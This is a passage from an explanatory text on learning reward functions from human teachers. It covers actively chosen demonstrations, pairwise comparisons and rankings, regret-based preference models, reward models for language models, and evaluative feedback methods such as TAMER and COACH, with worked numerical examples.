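The taxi drivers were just doing their jobs, but a learner that has to ask for each demonstration faces the objection that demonstrations soon become repetitive. Cakmak and Thomaz point out in *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* (2011) that showing a robot the same skill many times becomes cumbersome for the teacher. Repeats are still useful if the teacher makes mistakes. In the room example, a second demonstration of A raises "Speed" from 67% to 89%. But repeats can't show whether the teacher would accept a longer detour to keep the rug clean, so at some point the robot has to ask for a demonstration from a different starting point.

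Lopes and colleagues were the first to let the learner choose the state in which the teacher demonstrates a single action. The learner samples rewards from its posterior, computes the policy that each one implies, and picks the state where these policies disagree most about how likely each action is.

The simplest test has 21 positions on a line from −1 to 1, and the teacher wants to be at 0.15. The initial demonstrations show only that the teacher moves inwards from both ends. The learner then asks about 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, much like someone guessing a number by repeatedly halving the range.

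In a grid of 225 squares where only the position of the goal was unknown, this learner needed about a third as many answers as one that asked about random squares. When every square of a 100-square grid had its own unrelated reward, choosing the questions brought no apparent benefit, because an answer about one square gave little information about what to do in the others. The benefit of choosing which demonstrations to ask for therefore depends on the learner already having features, or some other structure, that connect one situation to another.

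Choosing queries by disagreement between policies can also lead the learner to ask about the wrong state. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues give a counterexample in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In one state, the first action is certainly the best, because its reward is either 5 or 7 and the alternative's is 1. In the other state, the learner doesn't know which action is better. Lopes and colleagues' measure selects the first state because the exact probability of the best action is uncertain there, even though the answer wouldn't change what the robot does.

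Bajgar and colleagues let the learner choose a starting state and ask for a whole trajectory from it. Their measure for learning a reward is the expected information gain, which we can write as

$$\text{EIG}(s) = H(\xi \mid s) - \mathbb{E}_r\left[H(\xi \mid r, s)\right]$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty, in bits, about which trajectory the teacher will show from state $s$. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward. For the four routes, the terms are 1.97 and 1.75 bits, so a demonstration gives about 0.22 bits of information about the reward. Most of the uncertainty about the trajectory comes from the teacher's inconsistency.

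An earlier method by Kweon and colleagues leaves out the second term. Suppose the robot could also start in a corner from which four routes are equally good under all three rewards. The first term would be 2 bits there, slightly more than at the original start, so a learner using only that term would ask for a demonstration from the corner. The demonstration would teach it nothing, so it would ask the same question again. Bajgar and colleagues built a small grid world with a "jail" square where all actions are equivalent, and a learner using the earlier method asked for a demonstration from the jail every time. Choosing queries by expected information gain led to an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

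The other measure, PAC-EIG, focuses on the robot's decisions. A robot that knows to avoid lava has little need to know exactly how bad lava is, so PAC-EIG doesn't select questions about that. The two measures often did about equally well. But in a 100-square grid with only two possible starting squares, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the robot will often visit did much better, and by step 50 the robot's policy was as good as the optimal one. In another grid, an older method that queries the teacher where the robot's policy risks the largest loss roughly matched both measures, so the advantage isn't universal.

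Whole trajectories aren't always the best query either. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, the learner gained more from one trajectory, averaging nearly nine steps, than from one isolated action, but less than from the same number of actions in separately chosen states. Whether to ask for trajectories depends on how much easier it is for a person to drive for a minute than to answer nine unconnected questions, which these experiments can't measure because their experts were simulated.

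A learner can also ask for something between a whole trajectory and a single action. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that a robot learning to pour water could start the movement and ask the teacher to finish it, or ask for a demonstration that ends in a particular position. Ijju mentions requests in which the learner also supplies waypoints for the trajectory to pass through.

The learner can also ask for demonstrations in a different environment. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use several environments because demonstrations in just one can't reveal the whole reward, however many the expert gives. Their learner requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn until it has a reliable rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment where the best behaviour depends most on the parts of the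 reward it knows least about. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments. This approach makes sense when changing the environment takes little effort compared with the expert's time, as when a laboratory changes the weight of an object or a driving simulator changes the road conditions.

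### Teachers who can't do it well

All of this assumes that the teacher can do the task. If the teacher is only moderately clumsy, the Boltzmann model works well because it accounts for mistakes, and the robot can end up doing the task better than its teacher. For example, a teacher with the "Speed" reward takes route A only half the time and gets 2.25 on average, while a robot that has correctly identified the reward takes A every time and gets 3.

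The model doesn't account for mistakes that are always in the same direction. If the joystick is sluggish and everyone swings too wide around the rug, the learner will infer that people prefer to stay far from the rug, and more demonstrations will make it more confident. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proposes learning from a mixed group of demonstrators, so that none has to be nearly optimal. This helps if their weaknesses differ, but the paper warns that the learned reward can inherit systematic errors.

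Sometimes the best behaviour is too hard for the teacher to demonstrate. Suppose a teacher with the "Compromise" reward can't steer precisely enough to follow the edge of the rug (C), and demonstrates B, their second choice. A learner that assumes C was available gives "Compromise" a probability of 29%. A learner that accounts for C being out of reach compares B only with A and D, and gives it 40%. A robot using the learned reward can then still follow the edge, even though its teacher couldn't. But this correction requires information about what the teacher is able to do, which the learner usually lacks.

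For some tasks, people also can't give a useful demonstration. The Gradient gives the example of a simulated figure learning to run. Anyone can see whether it is running properly, but working out the right sequence of joint movements by hand is almost impossible. Bajgar and colleagues accept that comparisons are useful when good demonstrations are hard to give, although they expect each comparison to provide less information than a demonstration.

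### Written demonstrations for language models

For a language model, a demonstration is a prompt together with an answer written by a person. People can usually write a decent answer, so lack of skill is less of a problem, at least for everyday requests. Developers mostly use these examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to make the written answer more probable, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This trains the model to imitate the answers but doesn't produce a reward function. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) explains that demonstrations are usually used for fine-tuning, while the rewards for reinforcement learning come from people's preferences or automatic checks of the answer.

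*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) compares fine-tuning with inverse reinforcement learning. Both maximise the probability of the demonstrations, but inverse reinforcement learning also requires the model's behaviour to be optimal under some reward. One argument for adding this requirement is that pure imitation does poorly on long tasks. The bound on how much worse an imitator can do than the expert grows with the square of the task's length.

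Several research groups inferred rewards from written demonstrations in 2025 and 2026. They face the same kind of sum as before, but with even more terms, so it is impossible to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. A common solution is to compare the demonstrations with answers the model generates. Wiliński and colleagues' method, PARED, trains a small classifier to tell the two apart using a short list of features of the whole answer, then turns the result into a reward that people can inspect. They report improvements both from using the reward to pick the best of several answers and from using it to train the model further, with or without fine-tuning beforehand.

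*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning. A judge estimates how likely an answer is to be the reference answer, and that probability is the model's only reward. RARO, a 2025 method by Cai and colleagues, also uses demonstrations alone and trains a single model both to write answers and to judge them. AIRL-S, a method by Jin and colleagues from the same year, combines demonstrations with correctness checks. It keeps only reasoning examples that reached a correct result and adds a separate reward for correct answers.

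A reward learned this way measures how much an answer resembles the demonstrations, which isn't quite the same as how much anyone likes it. If the writers kept their examples short because they were in a hurry, a classifier that uses length as a feature will reward short answers, whether or not the writers cared about length.

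## The case for asking for comparisons

A teacher answering a comparison only has to judge two attempts, which people can often do even when they can't perform the task themselves. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses comparisons because people find it hard to demonstrate some motions, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and to put a number on how good a motion is.

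Comparisons can help even when the teacher is good at the task. Bıyık and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. A learner that inferred the reward from their own driving would get it wrong, however many trips it recorded. If the learner instead shows them two videos of the car driving, they can choose the one they would prefer as passengers.

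Neither option in a comparison has to be good. Suppose the robot never shows the teacher route C, which runs along the edge of the rug. The teacher picks B (around the rug) over A (across it), and then A over D (staying put). These two answers make "Compromise" the most probable reward, at 44%, and the best route under that reward is C.

### From a choice to a belief

With only two options, the Boltzmann-rational formula has two terms in its denominator. Dividing the top and bottom by the first term gives

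$$P(A \succ B \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the teacher prefers A to B. This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A pulls ahead.

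In the route example, each extra point of reward doubles the odds that the teacher picks an option. A teacher with the "Speed" reward gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1, so they pick A with probability 8/(8 + 2) = 0.80. The probability is 2/(2 + 8) = 0.20 under "Off the rug" and 2/(2 + 4) = 0.33 under "Compromise". Because the three rewards started out equally likely, if the teacher picks A, the learner divides each of these probabilities by their total, 1.33. Its belief becomes 0.60 for "Speed", 0.15 for "Off the rug" and 0.25 for "Compromise". The probability of "Compromise" falls less than that of "Off the rug" because "Compromise" scores B only one point higher than A, so picking A is a smaller mistake.

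### Cutting the space of weights

With a linear reward, the difference between two trajectories is the weights multiplied by the difference in features. If the teacher never makes mistakes and prefers $\xi_1$ to $\xi_2$, the true weights must satisfy

$$w \cdot \big(\phi(\xi_1) - \phi(\xi_2)\big) \geq 0$$

The weights for which the left side is zero form a plane through the origin. From the teacher's answer, the learner can infer which side of the plane the true weights are on and discard everything on the other side. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, treat the teacher's answer as only the sign of this product.

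For example, suppose the teacher wants the robot to save time and stay off the rug, so that each second carries a penalty of $a$ and each rug square a penalty of $b$. The robot offers a 10-second route over three rug squares and a 16-second route that avoids the rug. If the teacher picks the first, then $10a + 3b \leq 16a$, so the penalty for a rug square is at most that of two seconds. The robot next offers a 12-second route over two rug squares and a 14-second route that avoids the rug. If the teacher picks the second, then $14a \leq 12a + 2b$, so the penalty for a rug square is at least that of one second. Together, the two answers put the penalty for a rug square between that of one second and that of two.

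A real teacher's answer makes weights on the wrong side of the plane less likely rather than ruling them out. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies the probability of each set of weights by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on which side of the plane the weights are on and how far they are from it. Weights just on the wrong side lose about half their probability, and those far from the plane on that side lose nearly all of it.

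### Rankings, ties and sliders

Bıyık and colleagues concede that a comparison of two trajectories can give at most one bit of information. One way to get more from the teacher is to ask for a ranking of several trajectories. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the teacher picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on:

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2 \succ \dots \succ \xi_K \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{\beta r(\xi_j)}}$$

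Suppose the teacher ranks A first, C second and B last. This ranking has probability 8/14 × 4/6 = 0.38 under "Speed", 0.03 under "Off the rug" and 0.10 under "Compromise", so the learner's belief in "Speed" rises to 75%. If the teacher had only picked A as the best of the three, "Speed" would have risen to 65%, with the other two rewards at 19% and 16%. Ranking C above B separates those two and lowers "Off the rug" to 7%, because a teacher who wants to protect the rug is unlikely to rank the edge route above the detour.

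The learner can also let the teacher say that two options are about equal. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, model this with a number δ, the smallest difference a person can notice:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + \beta\,(r(B) - r(A))}}, \qquad P(\text{about equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

When δ = 0, the answer "about equal" has zero probability and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. When δ = ln 2, a teacher comparing A with B answers "about equal" 22% of the time under "Speed" or "Off the rug" and 30% of the time under "Compromise", so that answer raises the probability of "Compromise" from 33% to 40%. Choosing A or B is also stronger evidence than it was without the "about equal" option, because the teacher could have declined to choose. Picking A now raises the probability of "Speed" to 68% instead of 60%.

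In the simulations for *Asking Easy Questions*, adding this option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise* (Holladay, Javdani and colleagues, 2016) describes a learner that lets people report that they are unsure and uses those reports to choose later questions. The paper's user study suggests that this learner needs fewer questions than methods that force a choice, with nearly the same accuracy.

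A slider also records how strongly the teacher prefers one option. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), the teacher can set the slider anywhere from −1 (strongly prefers the second trajectory) to 1 (strongly prefers the first). An ideal teacher sets it in proportion to the difference in reward, and moves it all the way to one end once the difference reaches some fraction of the largest difference possible in that task. Suppose that fraction is 1 and the robot shows A and C. The largest difference is 2 points under all three rewards, so the teacher sets the slider to 0.5 under "Speed", 0 under "Off the rug" and −1 under "Compromise". One answer from an error-free teacher would identify the reward, but a forced choice couldn't, because a teacher with the "Off the rug" reward would have to choose at random.

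A slider setting between the two ends gives an equation on the weights instead of an inequality, so the remaining weights lie on a plane rather than anywhere to one side of it. Wilde and colleagues prove that, for error-free answers to the same questions, the slider's worst-case error is never larger than that of a plain choice. But some people move the slider to the end for a mild preference, so the learner has to estimate each person's cut-off along with the weights. It also has to allow for imprecise placement, which Wilde and colleagues model by adding random noise to the slider's position. The slider helped in their driving simulation, and two studies with people and a real robot suggested that it helps in practice too.

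### Choosing which pair to show

A robot with a thousand possible trajectories has nearly half a million pairs to choose from, and comparing most of them would reveal little about the reward. Sadigh and colleagues select pairs by volume removal. For each possible answer, the learner multiplies the probability of every candidate reward by the chance of that answer if that reward were correct. The volume removed is the amount by which the sum of these products falls below 1. The learner picks the pair whose less helpful answer removes the most volume. In a simulated driving task, this method reached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't actively choose their questions.

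*Asking Easy Questions* exposed a flaw in this rule. If the robot shows the same trajectory twice, the teacher picks each copy half the time, whatever their reward function is. Either answer halves the probability of every candidate, so the volume removed is 50%, the highest score a pair can get. But after the learner rescales the probabilities, its belief is unchanged. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options is always among the best possible questions under this rule. They argue that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best question tended to stop at other, more useful ones.

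Their remedy is to choose the pair whose answer has the highest mutual information with the reward. This is the same quantity as the expected information gain that Bajgar and colleagues use to choose demonstrations. For a comparison, this gain is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the teacher's average uncertainty. A good question therefore has an answer that the learner can't predict but the teacher can give confidently. For two identical options, both uncertainties are 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

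The table gives both scores for the route example, with the three rewards equally likely.

| Pair shown | Volume removed by the less helpful answer | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| A and C | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| A and D | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| A and B | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| C and D | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| B and D | 0.39 | 0.02 |

A and B are the most informative pair, but volume removal ranks them below four other pairs, including the useless one. It favours pairs whose two answers are about equally likely overall, whether because the candidate rewards predict different answers or because the teacher would be guessing.

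Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules in four simulated tasks, including driving a car, tossing an object into a basket and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. For each task they drew 100 random sets of true weights and let the learner pick from 500,000 candidate questions. With information gain, the learner found the weights faster in every task, with or without the "about equal" option, and received fewer wrong answers.

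They then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 shuffled questions, 15 chosen by each rule, without knowing which rule had chosen which. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they were also less likely to report that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. Before starting, participants had ranked the features by importance to keep their answers consistent. People who haven't thought about the features might answer less reliably.

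The theory behind information gain is weaker than the 2019 paper claimed. Both rules pick the best single question at each step without planning ahead, and the paper offered a proof that such a learner would still come close to the best possible sequence of questions. In 2020, Bıyık and colleagues wrote that information gain has no such guarantee because it lacks adaptive submodularity, a property the proof requires. Volume removal does have a guarantee, but only about the volume removed, and a question with identical options also removes a lot of volume.

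The learner can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. It can assign each question a penalty, for example for the teacher's time, and stop once no question's gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.25 bits per question, the robot in the route example would never ask for a comparison.

Searching for the best pair can keep the teacher waiting, so Bıyık and Sadigh have the learner prepare ten questions at a time. The ten highest-scoring pairs would often be nearly identical. Their best-developed method therefore starts with the 200 highest-scoring pairs, finds the two that are most alike, drops the less informative one, and repeats this until ten are left. Working in batches means the learner needs more answers overall, because it can't use the answer to one question to choose the next one in the same batch.

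### Showing the teacher better options

A robot that chooses questions for the information their answers will provide can look as if it isn't learning. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The robot is least able to predict an answer when the options score equally under its current best guess of the reward. With a linear reward, it can get such options by varying only the features that have little or no weight in that guess, and the resulting trajectories tend to score close to zero. As the guess becomes more accurate, the teacher's own scores for these trajectories also approach zero. The robot may therefore still be showing mediocre attempts after dozens of answers, even if it has learned what the teacher wants.

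An alternative, CMA-ES, searches directly for trajectories that people like. It samples options from a normal distribution in feature space, asks the teacher to rank them, and shifts the distribution towards the highest-ranked ones. The options improve with each round but tend to become similar, which makes them hard to rank. Dennler and colleagues' method, CMA-ES-IG, draws a larger sample from the same distribution, groups it into a few clusters, and shows the teacher the trajectory at the centre of each. "IG" stands for information gain, though the method doesn't calculate it and instead relies on the options being spread out.

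In a simulation, 100 users each ranked four options 30 times. CMA-ES-IG showed better options than either alternative, but it didn't always learn the reward more accurately. The table gives the average agreement between the learned and true weights, where 1 is perfect.

| Number of features | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
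| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

With 32 features, information gain also took more than six seconds to find each question, while CMA-ES-IG took about 0.005 seconds.

In four simulated design and control tasks, each with four features, information gain was again the most accurate. Dennler and colleagues report that CMA-ES-IG came within 0.03 of the other methods on every task. But by their own averages, the gap was 0.05 in the task of designing a robot's voice, where agreement was 0.80 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.85 for information gain.

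The study with people had 14 participants, who taught one robot how to hand over a marker, a cup or a spoon and another how to gesture happiness, sadness or anger. They ranked three options at a time. When they ranked the three methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), CMA-ES-IG averaged 1.48, CMA-ES 0.89 and information gain 0.63. They also felt that the robot adapted to them more under CMA-ES-IG, but the difference in ease of use between it and information gain was not statistically significant. These are all opinions about the teaching process. The study can't show which method best learned a person's true weights, because nobody can observe them. When a reward has few features, a designer may have to choose between learning it more accurately and making the teacher more satisfied.

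### Comparing parts of a trajectory

Whole trajectories can take a long time to watch, so many learners show short segments instead. It is then less clear what people are judging. The usual assumption is that they add up the reward earned during each segment, which researchers call the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge regret, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a segment σ is

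$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that an ideal robot would collect from state $s$ onwards.

Suppose a robot starts five steps from a door and loses 1 point for every step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in the other two steps away. The partial return is −2 in both clips, so if people judge by partial return, as is usually assumed, they would choose at random. The first clip ends three steps from the door, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With β at ln 2, a person who judges by regret picks the first clip 94% of the time.

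Regret also treats luck differently from partial return. A clip in which someone buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but regret still counts buying the ticket as a poor decision. When outcomes are uncertain, Knox and colleagues calculate regret by comparing the average value of the chosen action with that of the best action, ignoring what happened afterwards.

The two models agree when actions have deterministic outcomes and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end. The choice of model therefore doesn't affect the four routes, since the robot shows each in full.

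Knox and colleagues designed a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid to find out which model fits people better. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two per move. Players first learned these amounts and practised driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 players.

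Each model's score was its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer a player chose. Guessing has a loss of 0.69, which corresponds to a typical probability of 50%. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62 (about 54%) and the regret model had a loss of 0.57 (about 57%). The regret model was better, but neither predicted individual answers well.

The difference had more effect on the learned behaviour when data were scarce. The regret model produced a near-optimal driver more often with 18 to 91 answers, and both models always did with 181 or more. The comparison favoured partial return because Knox and colleagues had collected some of the clips to help it. Without those clips, the partial return model produced a driver worse than one moving at random. Knox and colleagues also prove that regret-based answers can identify the best behaviour in cases where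 answers based on partial return cannot.

The regret model assumes that people recognise good behaviour, which becomes less likely as the task gets harder. It also takes more computation, because the learner must work out the best possible behaviour for every candidate reward before it can calculate the regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that partial return remains appealing for its simplicity. But a learner that assumes partial return when people are judging regret will misinterpret their answers. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) finds that such a learner instead learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, and then treats that quantity as the reward.

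### Comparisons for language models

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare pairs of short segments of a program's behaviour. Knox and colleagues list this paper first among the works that learn from comparisons by assuming partial return. Their list also includes the projects in which OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind trained language models on human preferences between 2019 and 2022. In 2022 Knox and colleagues called the fine-tuning of language models arguably the most influential use of the method, and human preferences were still a usual source of reward for these models in 2026.

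For a language model, a comparison consists of a prompt and two answers. The learner is usually a neural network, the reward model, which reads the prompt with one answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

which is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability with β at 1. Suppose the network scores the two answers 2.0 and 0.5. It then expects the person to pick the first with a probability of 82%. If they do, the loss is 0.20 and training changes the scores only slightly. If they pick the second, the loss is 1.70 and the push to bring the scores closer together is about four and a half times as strong. Nobody has to write a list of features, because the network learns from the text which properties of an answer go with being chosen.

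The choice between the partial return and regret models matters less here, as long as each answer is treated as a complete task. Both answers start from the same prompt and nothing follows them, so the two models agree. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* notes that the main method for fine-tuning language models from human feedback can be derived from either model. The models can differ when the conversation continues. A clarifying question may be worth little in itself but lead to a much better answer on the next turn, and only the regret model counts that benefit.

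## The case for asking for labels and ratings

A comparison shows which of two attempts the teacher prefers, but not whether either is acceptable. A teacher who prefers the long route around the rug to the route across it might be happy with the long route, or might rather the robot stayed put. A label query addresses this directly by asking for a yes, a no or a score on a single trajectory.

As with comparisons, the teacher doesn't have to be able to do the task. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, add that a teacher may see that a robot did badly without knowing exactly why. That teacher would find it hard to give advice but could easily give a thumbs down.

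A score can convey an absolute level, which a comparison does not. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding 10 to every score in the four-route table would leave the probability of every comparison unchanged, but a teacher scoring the routes one by one would report different numbers. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) adds that ratings can be cheaper and easier to provide, and that how useful a comparison is depends heavily on which items the learner pairs. But it acknowledges that a comparison has an unambiguous meaning. The meaning of a "good" or "bad" label is much less clear, and researchers have interpreted it in several incompatible ways.

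### Feedback as a measurement

Knox and Stone's system, TAMER (short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), treats feedback as a measurement. It assumes a function H(s, a) that gives the approval action $a$ deserves in state $s$. The learner estimates this function from the teacher's button presses and then takes whichever action has the highest estimated approval. With a linear model, feedback of size $h$ changes the weights by

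$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(h - w \cdot \phi(s,a)\big)\,\phi(s,a)$$

where α is a small step size. If the learner predicted 0.2 and the teacher gives 1, the error is 0.8, and the new weights make similar actions look better. If the teacher gives no feedback, the weights stay the same, because the teacher may have stopped paying attention.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would add up the approval from all future steps, but TAMER considers only the approval for the next action. A teacher who praises a move has presumably already considered where it leads. Adding up feedback can also reward the wrong behaviour. If a teacher gives 2 points for a step towards the door and takes away 1 for a step back, a robot that adds up its points gains one each time it steps forwards and back, so it can keep gaining points without ever reaching the door. TAMER would choose the forward step because that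 step has the higher rating.

In a fast task, the learner also has to work out which action the feedback was about. Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley and acts about every 150 milliseconds. They assumed people respond after 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a button press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

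The learners trained with labels improved quickly at first, but other programs eventually did better. Nineteen people trained the car, and on average it beat a standard learning program tuned for 20 episodes, but only for the first five episodes. In Tetris, nine people trained players that cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. Another program cleared 5 lines at that point and took 120 games to reach 50. Programs that searched over whole strategies cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the human trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the player further.

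### Feedback that depends on the learner

TAMER's function gives an action the same approval no matter how well the learner is doing. Knox and Stone suspected that real teachers raise their standards as the learner improves, but didn't test this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

They recruited people online to train a virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from punishments such as scolding to rewards such as treats. For two rounds, some trainers saw a bad dog that walked straight over the green squares. Others saw an "alright" dog that took an unnecessary detour, or a good dog that took the shortest permitted path. In the third round, every dog took the detour. On average,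 trainers rated the first step of that round +9.8 if they had been training the bad dog, −18.3 if they had been training the alright dog, and −10.8 if they had been training the good dog.

The same step earned praise or punishment depending on what the dog had done before. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore interpret feedback as an advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

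$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here π is the learner's current policy, $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ when the learner follows π, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total if it first takes action $a$ and then follows π. Suppose a teacher with the "Speed" reward is training a robot that always goes round the rug (B, worth 1). If the robot tries the edge (C, worth 2), the advantage is +1 and the teacher approves. Once the robot has learned to go straight across (A, worth 3), the edge has an advantage of −1 and the teacher disapproves.

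The dog experiment rules out a fixed standard, but its results only partly fit the advantage formula. The alright dog did exactly what it had done before, so its advantage was zero, yet on average people punished it more than they punished the good dog for getting worse. They may have been comparing the dog's behaviour with what they wanted it to do instead of with what it had done before.

MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), puts the feedback $f$ directly into a standard formula for improving a policy:

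$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

The θ's are the numbers that control the policy. Praise makes the action more likely and punishment less likely, in proportion to the size of the feedback. COACH never estimates a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, a 2019 paper, applies the same update with feedback of −1, 0 or 1 and notes that such feedback indicates only the direction in which to change the policy.

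One of MacGlashan's co-authors used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them but failed at the two that combined simpler behaviours. It also tended to forget what it had learned. The researchers first gave it many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it one small reward for this, it drove forward. TAMER had treated the small reward as a new, lower measurement of how good staying still was, whereas under COACH any praise strengthens the behaviour.

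The trainer in these tests knew the algorithm well, so the results are weak evidence of how an ordinary user would fare. MacGlashan and colleagues argued that COACH converges to a locally optimal policy if the feedback equals the advantage. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that it can behave suboptimally under three kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges under all three.

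### Feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues' expected-trajectory reading, described earlier, treats approval as a choice between what the robot did, ξ, and what the teacher expected it to do:

$$P(\text{good} \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi)}}{e^{\beta r(\xi)} + e^{\beta r(\xi_{\text{expected}})}}$$

INQUIRE replaces the one expected trajectory with all the possible ones:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta r(\xi')}}, \qquad P(\text{no} \mid r) = 1 - P(\text{yes} \mid r)$$

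If the robot crosses the rug (A) and asks whether that was right, a "yes" raises the probability of "Speed" from 33% to 67%, as a demonstration of A would. A "no" lowers it only to 22%.

INQUIRE uses a slightly different formula to estimate how informative a label would be. In his appendix, Callaghan compares the chance of demonstrating the shown trajectory with the average chance of demonstrating another one, then rescales the two numbers to add up to 1. This makes a "yes" to A weaker, putting "Speed" at 56%, and a "no" stronger, putting it at 15%. The two formulas would differ more with a thousand routes, because the sum over the other routes would be 999 times their average.

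The choice of interpretation can also change which reward looks most likely. Suppose the robot has always crossed the rug (A), but one day it follows the edge (C) instead and the teacher says "bad". The table shows what the learner would infer.

| What "bad" means | "Speed" | "Off the rug" | "Compromise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| C has a low reward (measurement, as in TAMER) | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| C is worse than the usual route, A (advantage, as in COACH) | 62% | 37% | 1% |
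| C is worse than the expected route, if that was A | 49% | 37% | 15% |
| C is worse than the expected route, if that was B | 23% | 55% | 23% |
| The teacher would have chosen a route other than C (INQUIRE) | 35% | 41% | 24% |

TAMER and COACH don't assign probabilities to reward functions, so the first two rows need an extra assumption. The assumption is that "bad" means a score of 1 in the first row and a loss of one point in the second, and that errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point.

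If the teacher has the "Speed" reward, "bad" is a sensible response to a robot that has become slower. A learner that treats it as a measurement would start avoiding the rug, which would make the robot even slower. Only the first row preserves the absolute level, which is the main advantage of a score over a comparison. Every other row depends on differences between rewards, and would be the same if all four routes were worth 10 points more.

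### Finding the fault behind a "no"

A "no" is usually less informative than a "yes" because it leaves open what was wrong. Suppose a teacher approves a ten-step trajectory only if every step is good. A "yes" then means all ten steps are good, while a "no" rules out only one of the 1,024 possible patterns of good and bad steps.

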